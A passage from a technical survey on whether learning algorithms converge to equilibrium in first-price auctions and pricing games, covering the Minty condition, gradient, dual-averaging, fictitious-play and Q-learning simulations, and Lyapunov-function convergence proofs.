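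|F(β̂)·(β̂ − β)| ≤ C/√K for every allowed β.

For two bidders with uniform values, the constant C in the theorem's bound is about 38(1 + 1/δ²)/δ². If δ is 0.1, C is about 380,000, and the bound takes more than 10¹⁵ rounds to fall to 0.01. Each round also requires solving auxiliary variational inequalities. The theorem proves that a learning method can find the equilibrium, but its bound is far too loose to explain why simple methods find it quickly.

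### First-price auctions with one or two slopes

In the first-price auction with two bidders and uniform values, let e(v) = β(v) − v/2 be the gap between a bid and the equilibrium bid. Substituting it into the payoff derivative gives

D(v) = −( e(v) + v e′(v) )/β′(v).

In the second-price auction, where e(v) = β(v) − v, the derivative is −e(v)/β′(v), so a bidder always gains by moving the bid back towards equilibrium. In the first-price auction, the extra term v e′(v) can reverse this. If a bid is too high, e(v) is positive, but when e falls steeply enough as v rises, e(v) + v e′(v) is negative and the bidder gains by bidding even more. This happens where the bid function is much flatter than in equilibrium, because rivals' bids are then bunched together.

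It cannot happen if β has a single slope b. The gap is then (b − ½)v, which grows in proportion to v, so the two terms have the same sign. The derivative of a bidder's expected payoff with respect to their own slope is (1 − 2b)/(3b). Multiplying by b − ½ gives

F(b)(b − ½) = −2(b − ½)²/(3b),

which is negative for every slope other than ½. Bidders who can only choose a fixed fraction of their value therefore satisfy the Minty condition.

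With two slopes, the condition fails in part of the strategy set. The values in the table come from the gradient formula above, and the last column is the product of F and the displacement from the equilibrium (½, ½).

| Slopes (b₁, b₂) | Game gradient F | Product |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.1) | (0.594, 0.396) | 0.0198 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | (0.060, 0.056) | 0.0008 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | (0.017, 0.021) | −0.0003 |
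| (0.2, 0.8) | (0.078, −0.031) | −0.0328 |

At slopes of 0.8 and 0.1, a bidder with value ½ bids 0.40 and one with value 1 bids 0.45, compared with 0.25 and 0.50 in equilibrium. Bidders with values below 0.875 therefore bid more than in equilibrium, but those with values above ½ still want to raise their bids, because a small increase lets them outbid many more rivals.

The first slope is already too high, but its entry in the gradient is positive because bids for values above ½ contribute 0.625 to it, while bids for lower values contribute only −0.031. Bidders can raise their bids for values above ½ only by changing one of the two slopes, and b₁ is more effective because it raises all of these bids equally.

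The second slope moves in the right direction, from 0.1 towards 0.5, but too slowly to compensate. The displacement is (0.3, −0.4), so the distance to equilibrium is 0.5. One step of gradient ascent with a step size of 0.05 increases the distance to 0.503. Bichler and colleagues plot the gradients and find that play in this region moves away from equilibrium before turning back. In the longer paper, they prove convergence with a Lyapunov function that weights the two slopes differently.

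### Violations close to equilibrium

A violation far from equilibrium would still allow convergence from nearby. With any fixed number of slopes, the first-price equilibrium is in fact locally variationally stable. If all the slopes are close to ½, we can replace β′ by ½ in the formula for D(v), and the product becomes approximately

−2 ∫₀¹ e(v)(e(v) + v e′(v)) dv = −( ∫₀¹ e(v)² dv + e(1)² ).

This is negative unless the gap e is zero everywhere. With finitely many slopes, it also outweighs the approximation error if the slopes are close enough to ½. Projected gradient ascent with small steps therefore converges when the slopes start near ½.

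The neighbourhood shrinks as the number of slopes grows, and no such neighbourhood exists for arbitrary bid functions. To prove this, Bichler and colleagues add a small bump to the equilibrium bid function. The bidders bid v/2 up to a value a. The slope is then 4/5 on an interval of length h and 1/5 on the next interval of the same length, which brings the bid back to v/2. The bump peaks at 0.3h above the equilibrium bid.

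Suppose the bump starts at a = 0.8 and h is 0.1. A bidder with value 0.9 bids 0.48, which is above the equilibrium bid of 0.45. Just below this value, on the steep side, the payoff derivative is 0.42/0.8 − 0.9 = −0.375, so bidders want to lower their bids. Just above it, on the flat side, the derivative is 0.42/0.2 − 0.9 = 1.2, so bidders want to raise bids that are already too high. The effect is stronger on the flat side because bids there are closer together.

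Integrating over the two intervals gives

F(β)·(β − β*) = 0.16875 ah² + 0.075 h³.

This is positive for every such bump, however small h is. Bichler and colleagues measure the distance between two bid functions by adding the average difference in bids to the average difference in slopes. For the bump, this distance is 0.6h + 0.3h², which goes to zero as h does. Every neighbourhood of the equilibrium therefore contains bid functions at which the Minty inequality fails.

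The large change in slope is not essential. If the slopes on the two intervals are ½ + s and ½ − s, with s between 0 and ½, the product is

s²/(¼ − s²) · ( ash² + (s − ⅙)h³ ).

For any positive a and s, this is positive once h is small enough. The violation therefore also occurs when every slope is close to ½, provided the bump is narrow enough.

The problem also depends on the number of slopes. If we divide the range of values into m equal pieces and put the bump on the last two, the inequality fails when s exceeds 1/(6(m − 1)). With two pieces, this threshold is 1/6, so slopes of 0.7 and 0.3 violate the condition but slopes of 0.6 and 0.4 do not, as in the table. With 16 pieces, it is about 0.011. A bid function with more slopes approximates the true equilibrium problem better, but the Minty condition then guarantees convergence in a smaller region.

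A dip of the same size does not cause a violation. If the slope is first 1/5 and then 4/5, the bids fall below v/2 before they return to it. On the flatter side, bidders again want to raise their bids, but here the bids are too low, so raising them moves them towards equilibrium.

No other bid function is a Minty point either. Suppose β° were one, and let the bidders deviate slightly from v/2, first in some direction and then in the opposite direction. The gradient nearly reverses between the two cases, but the displacement from β° hardly changes. For a suitable direction, their inner product is therefore positive in one of the two cases, which violates the Minty condition. The first-price auction with two bidders and uniform values has no Minty point, so the convergence theorems for extragradient methods that require a Minty point do not apply.

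*Stability Beyond Minty* (2026) proves that the condition also fails arbitrarily close to equilibrium in a model of price competition.

### What a unique equilibrium secures

Bichler and colleagues do prove one helpful property of the first-price auction, that its symmetric equilibrium is the only solution of the variational inequality in the interior of their strategy set. They assume that the density of values lies between two positive constants. At an interior solution the gradient must be zero, so D(v) = 0 for almost every value v. As shown above, this condition is a differential equation, and it has only one solution with β(0) = 0.

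The strategy set must also contain the equilibrium bid function. The slope of this function is at least half the lowest density divided by the highest density, so any δ below that bound works. Letting δ go to zero extends the result to all bid functions whose slope stays above some positive number.

Someone who runs a gradient-based learning algorithm and sees the strategies settle on such a bid function can therefore conclude that they have reached the equilibrium, since this class contains no other rest point. For two bidders with uniform values, for example, the slopes must all end at ½.

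However, a unique equilibrium does not guarantee that learning converges. Matching pennies also has a unique equilibrium, and gradient ascent circles it. Bidders could in principle cycle through bid functions, or their bid functions could flatten until the slope reaches zero somewhere and the payoff derivative no longer exists. Bichler and colleagues saw neither problem in their numerical experiments with two slopes, but they could not rule out cycles in other auctions. Detecting cycles in a general dynamical system is PSPACE-complete, making it one of the hardest problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions* (2026) also notes that theory had not fully explained the convergence seen in experiments, even though the equilibrium is unique.

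A Lyapunov function would rule out cycles, but the bidders' payoffs do not provide one because they can rise or fall during learning. If both bid a fraction b of their value, each earns (1 − b)/3 on average. If they start at a quarter of their value, each gains by bidding a little more when the other does not change its strategy, so both raise their bids until they reach half their value, and their payoffs fall from 1/4 to 1/6. If they start above half their value, they lower their bids and their payoffs rise.

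The squared distance to equilibrium does not always fall either, as the example with slopes of 0.8 and 0.1 shows. But other measures of distance may fall when this one rises. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Payoff-Gradient Learning in Möbius Pricing Games* (2026) measures distance by the largest gap between a bid and its equilibrium value.

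## What learning algorithms do in simulated auctions

First-price auctions have no exact potential function, are not monotone, and in the simplest case have no Minty point. Learning algorithms in simulated auctions still tend to stop close to the equilibrium. But the simulations cover only the runs that were tried, so they don't prove that an algorithm would get there from every starting point, or that separate bidders who see only their own results would get there too.

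### Neural networks in self-play

*Equilibrium Learning in Combinatorial Auctions* (Heidekrüger, Sutterer and colleagues, 2021) represents each bid function with a small neural network that takes a value and returns a bid. The bidders learn by changing the network's parameters in the direction that raises their expected payoff.

That direction is hard to find from simulated auctions. In any single first-price auction, a slightly higher bid costs the winner slightly more and changes nothing for the loser, so the payoff has a slope of −1 or 0. Averaged over many auctions, these slopes give −G(v), which is only the second term of the payoff derivative D(v) from the previous section. The first term, the profit from overtaking rivals, comes from the jump in the payoff, which has no slope to average. Bidders who follow the averaged slopes therefore lower their bids until everyone bids zero, as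 happened when Heidekrüger and colleagues tried it.

Their method, Neural Pseudogradient Ascent, estimates the gradient by trial and error:

1. Add random noise to a bidder's parameters 64 times, which gives 64 slightly different bid functions.
2. Play each of them against the rivals' current networks in about 260,000 simulated auctions and record its average payoff.
3. Multiply each noise vector by the payoff it earned, and average the results. The average, suitably scaled, estimates the gradient.
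4. Move every bidder's parameters a small step along their estimated gradient, and repeat.

The altered bid functions win some auctions that the original would have lost, so their payoffs include the jumps.

The experiments cover 21 auction settings, 18 of them with a known equilibrium. In a first-price auction with two bidders and values uniform between 0 and 10, the learned bids differed from the equilibrium bids by a root mean square of 0.007 over all values. Using the learned bids against an equilibrium opponent did not measurably reduce a bidder's expected payoff of about 1.67. With ten bidders and normally distributed values with mean 15 and standard deviation 10, the difference in bids was 1.88, but the loss in expected payoff was only 0.017. A bidder with a low value almost never beats nine rivals, so bids at low values hardly affect the payoff and give the algorithm little information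 to learn from.

The method also works in combinatorial auctions, where bidders bid on bundles of items. In one standard model, two local bidders want one item each and a global bidder wants both. The local bidders win only if their combined bids beat the global bidder's, and each would prefer that the other pay. Under three pricing rules with known equilibria, the local bidders' learned bids were within 0.008 of equilibrium, for values between 0 and 1. In a first-price auction with six bidders and six items, which has no known equilibrium, the estimated gain from deviating was below 1 percent of each bidder's payoff after 81 minutes on one graphics card. *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* (2023) reports that later work extended the method to asymmetric bidders and two-sided markets.

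Before these runs, Heidekrüger and colleagues trained every network to bid the bidder's true value, because a network with random parameters may bid zero for every value and never recover. All the runs therefore began from nearly the same strategy, so they provide little evidence about learning from other starting points.

They also prove convergence under a condition that makes each bidder's expected payoff strictly concave in their own bid. Random checks didn't contradict this condition, but the first-price auction violates it. For example, when a rival uses the earlier bid function with slopes 0.8 and 0.1, the expected payoff of a bidder with value 1 is not concave, because its slope jumps from 0.25 just below a bid of 0.40 to 5.5 just above it.

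### Dual averaging on a grid

Bichler and colleagues avoid estimated gradients by making the auction finite. Their method, SODA (simultaneous online dual averaging), works as follows:

1. Replace the ranges of values and bids with 64 evenly spaced points each.
2. Give each bidder a table with the probability of every combination of value and bid. The entries start at random, but the total for each value must match the value distribution.
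3. Compute the expected payoff of every bid at every value against the rivals' current tables. A bidder's payoff is linear in their own table, so these numbers give the exact gradient.
4. Update the table by dual averaging. With an entropy penalty, this applies the exponential weights rule separately at each value.
5. Stop when no bidder could raise their payoff by more than 0.01 percent, or after 1,000 rounds.

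Symmetric bidders share one table. If the highest bid is tied, nobody wins. Bichler and colleagues chose this rule because it worked better than picking a winner at random.

They then tested the learned strategies in the original auctions with about four million random draws of the values. In the table, the first number is the share of payoff a bidder loses by using the learned strategy against equilibrium opponents, and the second is the root-mean-square distance from the equilibrium bids. All figures are averages over ten random starts.

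| Auction | Dual averaging (entropy) | Projected gradient ascent | Fictitious play |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, risk-averse bidders | 0.1%, 0.007 | 0.1%, 0.007 | 0.2%, 0.013 |
| Second-price, common value | 0.7%, 0.034 | 0.3%, 0.018 | 0.0%, 0.439 |
| Two items, two local bidders and a global one | 0.1%, 0.022 | 0.1%, 0.019 | 0.1%, 0.023 |
| Split contract | 0.9%, 0.024 | 2.9%, 0.097 | 17.7%, 0.039 |

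The distance of 0.007 in the first row is about half the gap between neighbouring bids on the grid, so the result could hardly be much better. In the common-value auction, the item is worth the same to all three bidders, but each has only a noisy estimate of its value. Fictitious play ended far from the equilibrium bids in this auction but still lost almost nothing. Bichler and colleagues attribute a similar result for another algorithm to errors at low values, where bids rarely matter.

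In the last auction, two suppliers bid for half of a contract or all of it. There is one equilibrium in which a single supplier gets the whole contract and a continuum in which the two share it at a high price. The algorithms always approached the shared equilibrium that is most profitable for the suppliers. The experiments don't show why the algorithms select this equilibrium.

The ten random starts gave nearly identical results in most auctions, which is better evidence about the effect of starting points than the neural networks provide, but still limited. A random table probably spreads the bids for each value over the whole range, so the ten tables are much more like each other than like a bid function with a nearly flat stretch, where the gradient can point away from equilibrium.

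Separate bidders could not run either method as described, because each step uses the rivals' complete strategies. Sharing a table also removes any difference between the bidders, and such differences drove players away from the mixed equilibrium in the hawk–dove game. *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions*, from October 2026, still assumes exact gradients in its formal result. It leaves open what happens when bidders learn from sampled auctions or have different value distributions.

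### Checking a candidate equilibrium

We can check whether an algorithm has found an equilibrium even when none of the convergence conditions hold. We hold the rivals' strategies fixed and compute the most that each bidder could gain by switching strategies. If no bidder can gain anything, the strategies form an equilibrium by definition.

The check is easy on a grid, because the best reply at each value is the bid with the highest expected payoff. Bichler and colleagues prove that an approximate equilibrium on the grid is also one in the original single-item auction, with an additional error proportional to the grid spacing. Heidekrüger and colleagues checked their neural networks by trying about 1,000 bids at each sampled value, which took so much computation that they did it only once every 100 rounds.

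If SODA's dual averaging converges under suitable step sizes, its limit is provably an equilibrium of the grid auction. But a simulation has finitely many rounds, so strategies that have almost stopped changing suggest convergence but don't prove it.

A small gain from deviating doesn't mean the bids are equally close to equilibrium. Suppose two bidders with uniform values both bid 40 percent of their value instead of the equilibrium 50 percent. The best deviation then raises a bidder's payoff by only 3.3 percent, or by 0.9 percent if both bid 45 percent. Halving the error in the bids cuts the gain to roughly a quarter, because a payoff is nearly flat around its maximum. In this example, SODA's threshold of 0.01 percent would correspond to bids about 1 percent away from equilibrium.

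Some applied work now includes such checks. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026) uses fictitious play to solve models of takeover auctions and reports the bidders' summed gain from deviating, which stays below about 0.01 throughout. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) also uses a damped form of fictitious play and notes that the method has no general convergence guarantee in first-price auctions.

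### Fictitious play and ties

*On the Role of Tie-Breaking Rules in the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Heymann, September 2026) gives a counterexample that shows why that guarantee is missing. Two bidders each have value 1 with probability ⅓ and value 0 otherwise. They can bid 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, and each wins a tie with probability ½. Bidders with value 0 bid 0. In the only symmetric equilibrium, bidders with value 1 bid 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 with probabilities 4/13, 3/13 and 6/13.

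If high-value rivals have always bid 0.1, the best reply is 0.2, which always wins. If they have always bid 0.2, the best reply is 0.3. If they have always bid 0.3, the bidder can only tie with them, and earns more by bidding 0.1 and winning only against rivals with value 0. The best replies therefore cycle from 0.2 to 0.3 to 0.1 and back to 0.2.

Heymann proves that fictitious play in continuous time moves away from the equilibrium. Play circles the equilibrium, and close to it each circuit multiplies the distance from it by about six. Further out, the growth stops and play approaches a fixed cycle, in which the frequency of the bid 0.3 swings between 29 and 71 percent, compared with 46 percent in equilibrium. New bids change the frequencies less as the record of past play grows, so each circuit takes about six times as many rounds as the one before.

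At any point on the cycle, a high-value bidder who bids according to the frequencies could gain at most about 1.3 percent by deviating. A test that tolerates gains of up to 2 percent would therefore count every point on the cycle as an approximate equilibrium, even though the frequencies never settle.

Convergence returns if both bidders get nothing when they tie, so that a bid wins only against strictly lower bids. Heymann proves this for two bidders who draw their values independently from the same finite distribution, use the same strategy and always bid below their value. Bidders with the lowest value settle first, on the highest bid below their value. Bidders with the second-lowest value then face a stable distribution of low bids. Bidders with higher values eventually stop bidding below them, so the strategy at the second-lowest value settles too. The proof repeats this step up to the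 highest value.

The result is an equilibrium of a slightly different auction. By deviating from it in the original auction, a bidder can gain at most half the largest value of (v − b)·q(b), where q(b) is the probability that the rival bids b. This bound is small if the grid is fine and no single bid is common. In the example it is ⅓, because the rival bids 0 with probability ⅔, but that is very loose. The new rule gives probabilities of 1/4, 9/28 and 3/7, and a bidder could gain only about 0.005 by deviating from them in the original auction.

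Heymann and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *An empirical study of Fictitious Play for estimating Nash equilibria*, had seen the same effect of ties in experiments. They also study correlated values. In one of their auctions, a hidden coin toss decides whether both values are uniform between 0 and ⅔ or between ⅓ and 1, so a bidder with a high value can infer that the rival's value is probably high too. Fictitious play reached a point where no bidder could gain more than 0.000012 by changing strategy. It also came close to equilibrium in 20 randomly generated auctions with correlated values. No theorem covers these cases, and Heymann and Mertikopoulos don't claim that the method converges in every first-price auction.

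### Q-learning bidders who settle on low bids

The methods described so far compare all bids using their expected payoffs, but a bidder in a real auction may learn only whether their own bid won. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) simulate such bidders with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

Two bidders value the item at 1 and choose among 19 bids from 0.05 to 0.95. Each keeps an estimate Q(b) of the long-run payoff of every bid b. After each auction, the bidder updates only the estimate for the bid just made:

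Q(b) ← 0.95·Q(b) + 0.05·(payoff + 0.99·max Q).

The bidder usually makes the bid with the highest estimate and occasionally tries a random one. These random trials become rarer over time.

In both auction formats, the only equilibrium of a single auction is for both bidders to bid 0.95. Over 1,000 runs of up to a million auctions each, bidders in the second-price auction settled on this equilibrium, with an average revenue of 0.95. In the first-price auction, average revenue was only 0.24, and each bidder earned about 0.38 per auction instead of the 0.025 they would earn at equilibrium.

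The low bids are not an equilibrium of the single auction. If both bid 0.25, each earns 0.375 on average, and either could earn 0.70 by bidding 0.30. The bidders settled there because they had almost stopped trying random bids. When Banchio and Skrzypacz kept the random trials going for 100 million auctions, the bidders moved among low bids without settling.

In a first-price auction, outdated estimates of what each bid earns bring the bids back down. Suppose two bidders both bid 0.20 until one tries 0.25 and starts winning every time. The other searches for a better bid and eventually also arrives at 0.25. Both now win half the time, as before, but pay more. Their estimates for 0.20 still reflect the time when both bid 0.20, so they return to it. In a second-price auction, a bidder who has overtaken the rival pays the rival's bid and gains nothing by staying just above it, so bids don't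 fall back in this way.

Banchio and Skrzypacz tested other explanations for the gap between the formats. One was that first-price bidders rarely find a profitable deviation because fewer higher bids are profitable for them. The gap remained when bidders tried only neighbouring bids, one of which is always profitable. It also remained when both formats started at low bids. With enough random trials, only second-price bidders climbed back to 0.95.

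First-price bids rise close to 0.95 if the auctioneer reveals the lowest bid that would have won. Bidders can then update all 19 estimates after every auction, so they see that the old low bid would now lose. Google began providing this information when it moved its display advertising auctions to the first-price format in 2019.

How far the result extends is uncertain. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) links the low revenue to specific implementations of symmetric Q-learning bidders. The bidders' values are also fixed and equal, unlike in most of the auctions where gradient methods succeed. Still, the independent learners in this experiment clearly stop far from the equilibrium that a solver with full information would find.

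### Budgets and return targets

Many advertisers ask bidding software to buy as much value as possible within a budget or at a minimum return on spending, rather than to maximise profit. The software sets bids by multiplying all of an advertiser's values by a common factor, which it adjusts as results come in. As described earlier, bidders with budgets converge in second-price auctions under a condition on how their spending responds to bids. Return targets can make a balanced outcome unstable even in a very small market.

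Suppose two advertisers compete in second-price auctions for two advertising slots. Advertiser 1 values the first slot at 2 and the second at 1, and advertiser 2 has the opposite values. Each wants the value they win to be at least what they pay. Their factors are m₁ and m₂, both close to 2, so each wins their preferred slot. Advertiser 1 then pays m₂ for a slot worth 2, and advertiser 2 pays m₁. If each factor rises or falls in proportion to the difference between value and payment,

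dm₁/dt = 2 − m₂, dm₂/dt = 2 − m₁.

Both factors stay constant when they both equal 2. But any difference between them, m₁ − m₂, grows at a rate equal to its size. If advertiser 1 starts slightly higher, advertiser 2 has to pay more and lowers their bids. This makes the first slot cheaper, so advertiser 1 can bid even more and eventually wins both slots. If advertiser 2 starts higher, the roles are reversed.

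When three advertisers form a ring, with each setting the price the next one pays, the same rule produces oscillations that grow until the winners change. Renato Paes Leme, Georgios Piliouras and colleagues showed in 2024 that bidding software with return targets can cycle forever.

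## Convergence proofs for auctions that use neither condition

A Lyapunov function can be any function that is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and falls along every learning path. It need not be a potential or the squared distance to equilibrium. Researchers have found such functions for the first-price auction. For bid functions with two slopes, the Lyapunov function weights errors in the two slopes differently. For arbitrary increasing bid functions, a proof from November 2026 uses only the largest error at any value. Both proofs assume symmetric self-play, in which all bidders share one bid function.

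### Weighting two slopes

Take two bidders with uniform values whose common bid function has slope b₁ for values up to ½ and slope b₂ above it. In an early version of their work, Bichler and colleagues could only show plots in which play reached the equilibrium (½, ½). In the longer paper, Bichler and colleagues prove it for gradient ascent in continuous time, with the function

h(b₁, b₂) = 10(b₁ − ½)² + 26(b₂ − ½)².

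The table shows how fast the ordinary squared distance and h change at four pairs of slopes.

| Slopes (b₁, b₂) | Change in squared distance | Change in h |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.1) | 0.040 | −4.67 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.002 | −0.34 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | −0.001 | −0.07 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | −0.066 | −0.96 |

At slopes of 0.8 and 0.1, the ordinary distance grows, as shown earlier, because the first slope moves away from ½. The second slope moves towards ½, and h falls because an error in that slope counts 2.6 times as much in h. From there, the first slope rises to about 0.94 before it turns back, and h falls throughout.

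To see that h falls everywhere, let a = b₁ − ½ and c = b₂ − ½. Inserting the game gradient gives

b₁b₂ · dh/dt = −( (5/6 + 5b₁/2) a² + (119b₁/12 − 5/6) ac + (91b₁/12) c² ).

An expression pa² + qac + rc² with positive p and r is positive except at a = c = 0 if q² < 4pr. Here q² < 4pr for every b₁ between 0.017 and 1.84. If the lowest allowed slope is 1/20, only values of b₁ between 1.84 and 1.95 remain. The slopes sum to at most 2, so b₂ is at most 0.16 for these values, and a direct check shows the expression is positive there too.

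Bichler and colleagues prove the same inequality differently, by writing b₁b₂ · dh/dt as a sum of three products. One factor in each product is b₁ − δ, b₂ − δ or 2 − b₁ − b₂, where δ is the lowest allowed slope. These factors are never negative on the strategy set. The other factor is a quadratic that is negative everywhere except at the equilibrium.

### The edges of the strategy set

Dropping the outward part of the gradient at an edge is equivalent to pushing play inwards. This never increases the ordinary distance to equilibrium, but it could increase a weighted distance. The proof therefore also requires that h does not rise when play moves straight inwards from an edge.

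The critical edge is b₁ + b₂ = 2, where moving inwards lowers both slopes equally. At slopes of 1.95 and 0.05, this reduces an error of 1.45 in the first slope but increases an error of 0.45 in the second. With weights of 10 and 26, the reduction outweighs the increase, because 10 · 1.45 is larger than 26 · 0.45. The second weight is 2.6 times the first. If this ratio were above about 3.2, h would rise at these slopes and the proof would fail. If it were below about 1.7, h would rise at some profiles with a nearly flat second piece.

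Bichler and colleagues found the weights with a linear program, which finds the best values of some unknowns under linear constraints. They could do this because both requirements are linear in the weights at any given pair of slopes. They imposed the requirements at the points of a grid, including points on the edges, and required whole-number weights. This gave only a candidate, because h could still rise between grid points, but the algebra above rules that out.

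### More than two slopes

With more slopes, the algebra becomes laborious, so Bichler and colleagues use a computer to find both the Lyapunov function and the argument that it works. The search relies on the fact that a sum of squared polynomials is never negative. They multiply the game gradient by all the slopes, which turns it into polynomials without changing any signs. They then look for a polynomial h whose required inequalities can all be written with sums of squares, multiplied where necessary by quantities that are never negative on the strategy set. This is a semidefinite program, an extension of linear programming in which some of the unknowns must form matrices with no negative eigenvalues.

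The solver found quadratic functions for two and three slopes and a polynomial of degree four for four slopes. The search for four slopes took 14 seconds, compared with about a tenth of a second for three. Only the function for two slopes has an exact proof. The results for three and four slopes are strong numerical evidence, but the solver works with rounded numbers and satisfies the conditions only up to small errors.

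For up to 16 slopes, Bichler and colleagues ran projected gradient ascent from 100 random starting points for each number of slopes. Because they drew these points uniformly from the whole strategy set, many of the bid functions had nearly flat stretches, where the Minty condition fails. This tests the effect of the starting point better than the earlier simulations, whose starting points were much more alike. The average distance to equilibrium kept falling during the runs, which lasted up to 100,000 rounds.

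However, convergence was slow with many slopes, for a reason that already appears with two. When bidders can adjust only one slope, a small error shrinks at a rate of 4/3 per unit of time. With two slopes, one combination of errors shrinks at a rate of 0.61, but another shrinks at only 0.10. In the slow combination, the first slope is too high and the second too low, or the reverse. These errors partly offset each other in the bids at high values, so bidders gain little by correcting them.

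### Price competition

*Stability Beyond Minty*, which Jan Höhener and Martin Bichler first posted in May 2026, applies the same kind of search to Bertrand competition. In this model, firms sell identical goods, and the firm with the lowest price serves the whole market. Each firm knows its own cost c, between 0 and 1, but not its rivals' costs. If the lowest price is p, buyers purchase (1 − p)ˢ units.

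With s = 0, buyers purchase one unit at any price up to 1, and the game is equivalent to a first-price auction in which a low cost corresponds to a high value and a low price to a high bid. With s = 1, demand falls linearly as the price rises. For two firms with uniformly distributed costs, the equilibrium price is (1 + c)/2 when s = 0 and (1 + 2c)/3 when s = 1.

The Minty condition fails arbitrarily close to equilibrium for every s in this family. It fails for the same reason as in the first-price auction. Where the pricing function is slightly too flat, firms may want to cut prices that are already too low.

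Pricing functions with a fixed number of linear segments can also violate the condition. Suppose there are n firms, and the probability that a firm's cost exceeds c is (1 − c)ˡ. If nearly flat segments are allowed, the condition fails when the number of segments is at least 2 and at least l(n − 1) + s.

Höhener and Bichler studied 81 games with two to four firms, two to four segments, and different cost distributions and demand functions. They paired each game with each of three learning rules, which gave 243 cases. One rule was projected gradient ascent, and the other two changed a slope more slowly when it was small. Using exact fractions, they confirmed that the Minty condition fails in at least 37 of the games, and therefore in at least 111 of the cases.

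The solver returned a candidate Lyapunov function in all 243 cases. For projected gradient ascent, a quadratic function was always enough. The other two rules sometimes needed polynomials of degree four or six. As before, the solver's rounded output is not a proof.

If such a function satisfies the conditions exactly, play also converges to the equilibrium in discrete time. It does so with probability one even if the gradients stay noisy, under the noise and step-size conditions given earlier for dual averaging.

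In six of the cases, the required rate of decrease was so small that the software rounded it to zero. The function might then never rise but also not always fall, which would not guarantee convergence. Close to equilibrium in these games, the slowest error shrinks by less than one part in two million per unit of time, so progress would be barely noticeable to the players even if play always converges.

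Even a separate proof for every number of segments would not cover arbitrary bid or pricing functions. The searches also grow quickly, with up to 181,800 unknowns for four segments or fewer.

### How errors travel through a bid function

Martin Bichler, Philip Hierhager and Jan-Sebastian Höhener avoid this problem in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Payoff-Gradient Learning in Möbius Pricing Games* by letting the bid at each value change separately, at a rate equal to its payoff derivative. In the two-slope model, by contrast, raising b₁ also raises every bid for values above ½.

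For two bidders with uniform values, the error is again e(v) = β(v) − v/2. The payoff derivative from the section on the variational tests is −(e + v e′)/β′, so the error changes over time according to

∂e/∂t = −(v/β′) · ∂e/∂v − e/β′.

The first term, called transport, moves the errors along the bid function towards higher values at speed v/β′. The second term, called damping, shrinks them at the rate 1/β′.

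While the bid function is smooth, the two effects together keep the product v · e constant as an error moves. For example, an overbid of 0.06 at value 0.4 shrinks to 0.03 by the time it reaches value 0.8. At value 1, the error leaves the bid function.

Now suppose the bid function has slope 0.8 up to value ½ and slope 0.2 above it.

| Value | Current bid | Equilibrium bid | Error | Change in bid per unit of time |
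|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.12 | −0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.50 |

A bidder with value 1 bids correctly but still raises the bid, because the flat stretch makes it easy to overtake rivals. The error spreads over the upper half faster than damping reduces it, and the mean-square error, divided by two, grows at a rate of 3/320. This is the same Minty violation as before, now for a bump that covers the whole range of values.

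The largest error nevertheless falls. At a smooth peak of e, the slope of e is zero, so the transport term vanishes and the bid function has slope ½. The equation there becomes ∂e/∂t = −2e. Transport can move a peak to other values but cannot make it higher. In the example, the largest error starts at 0.15 and falls like 0.15 exp(−2t). If the largest error is at value 1, the slope of e need not be zero there, but transport then helps reduce the error.

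The largest error would not work as a Lyapunov function when the bidders adjust slopes, because it can increase as they learn. At slopes of 0.8 and 0.1, the largest error is 0.15, at value ½. The bidders then raise b₁ to increase their bids at higher values, which also increases the error at ½. The choice of distance measure therefore depends on the learning rule as well as the game.

### Kinks and flat stretches

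The argument about peaks assumes a smooth bid function, but learning can destroy smoothness. Errors move faster where the bid function is flat. If a flat stretch lies just below a steep one, its errors catch up with those ahead, and the bend between the two stretches sharpens into a kink. Bichler, Hierhager and Höhener give an example in which the bid function starts smooth, with slopes between ¼ and ¾, and develops a kink before time 1/200.

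Completely flat stretches cause a different problem. The payoff jumps there, and the speed v/β′ is infinite, so the equation has no ordinary meaning.

The proof therefore uses viscosity solutions, a concept that Michael Crandall and Pierre-Louis Lions introduced in 1983 for equations whose solutions develop kinks. We compare the bid function with smooth functions that touch it from above or below at a single point, and differentiate those instead. At the point of contact, the smooth function's derivatives must satisfy the equation as an inequality, in one direction if the function touches from above and in the other if it touches from below. Where the bid function is smooth, the two inequalities together give back the original equation.

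Viscosity solutions of this equation obey a comparison principle: if one bid function starts below another at every value, it stays below as both evolve. We shift the equilibrium bid function up and down by the current largest error, and cut off any bids below zero or above the bidder's value. The current bid function lies between the two shifted ones, and by the comparison principle it stays between them as all three evolve. Learning moves both shifted functions towards equilibrium, so the largest error of the bid function between them must shrink. We can restart the argument at any later time, so the largest error keeps falling until it reaches zero.

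Suppose everyone starts by bidding zero. The learned bid function is then β(v) = u(t)v, where the common fraction u rises from 0 to ½ according to

t = −u/2 − ¼ log(1 − 2u).

The bids reach 25 percent of the bidders' values at time 0.05, 40 percent at time 0.20 and 49 percent at time 0.73. The earlier neural networks could get stuck at zero bids, but these exact dynamics move away from zero immediately.

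### Which games the theorem covers

The general theorem uses the language of price competition, where a player with cost c chooses a price β(c) and low prices win. A game belongs to the class if the derivative of a player's payoff always has the form

A(c) − B(c) · (β(c) − μ(c))/β′(c).

A(c) is the direct benefit of a higher price, which must not depend on the price itself. The second term is the loss from winning less often, and μ(c) is the break-even price, at which the player is indifferent between winning and losing a tie. Möbius pricing games get their name because the derivative, as a function of the slope β′, is a ratio of two linear expressions, called a Möbius transformation.

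The second term requires the benefit of winning a tie to be proportional to the distance between the price and the break-even price, and this requirement decides most cases.

| Game | Benefit of winning a tie at price p | In the class? |
|---|---|---|
| First-price auction, or price competition with fixed demand | p − c | Yes |
| The same with a platform that leaves the seller a share k of the price | kp − c | Yes |
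| Costs that also depend on rivals' information | p minus the expected cost, given the tie | Yes |
| Risk-averse players | A curved function of p − c | No |
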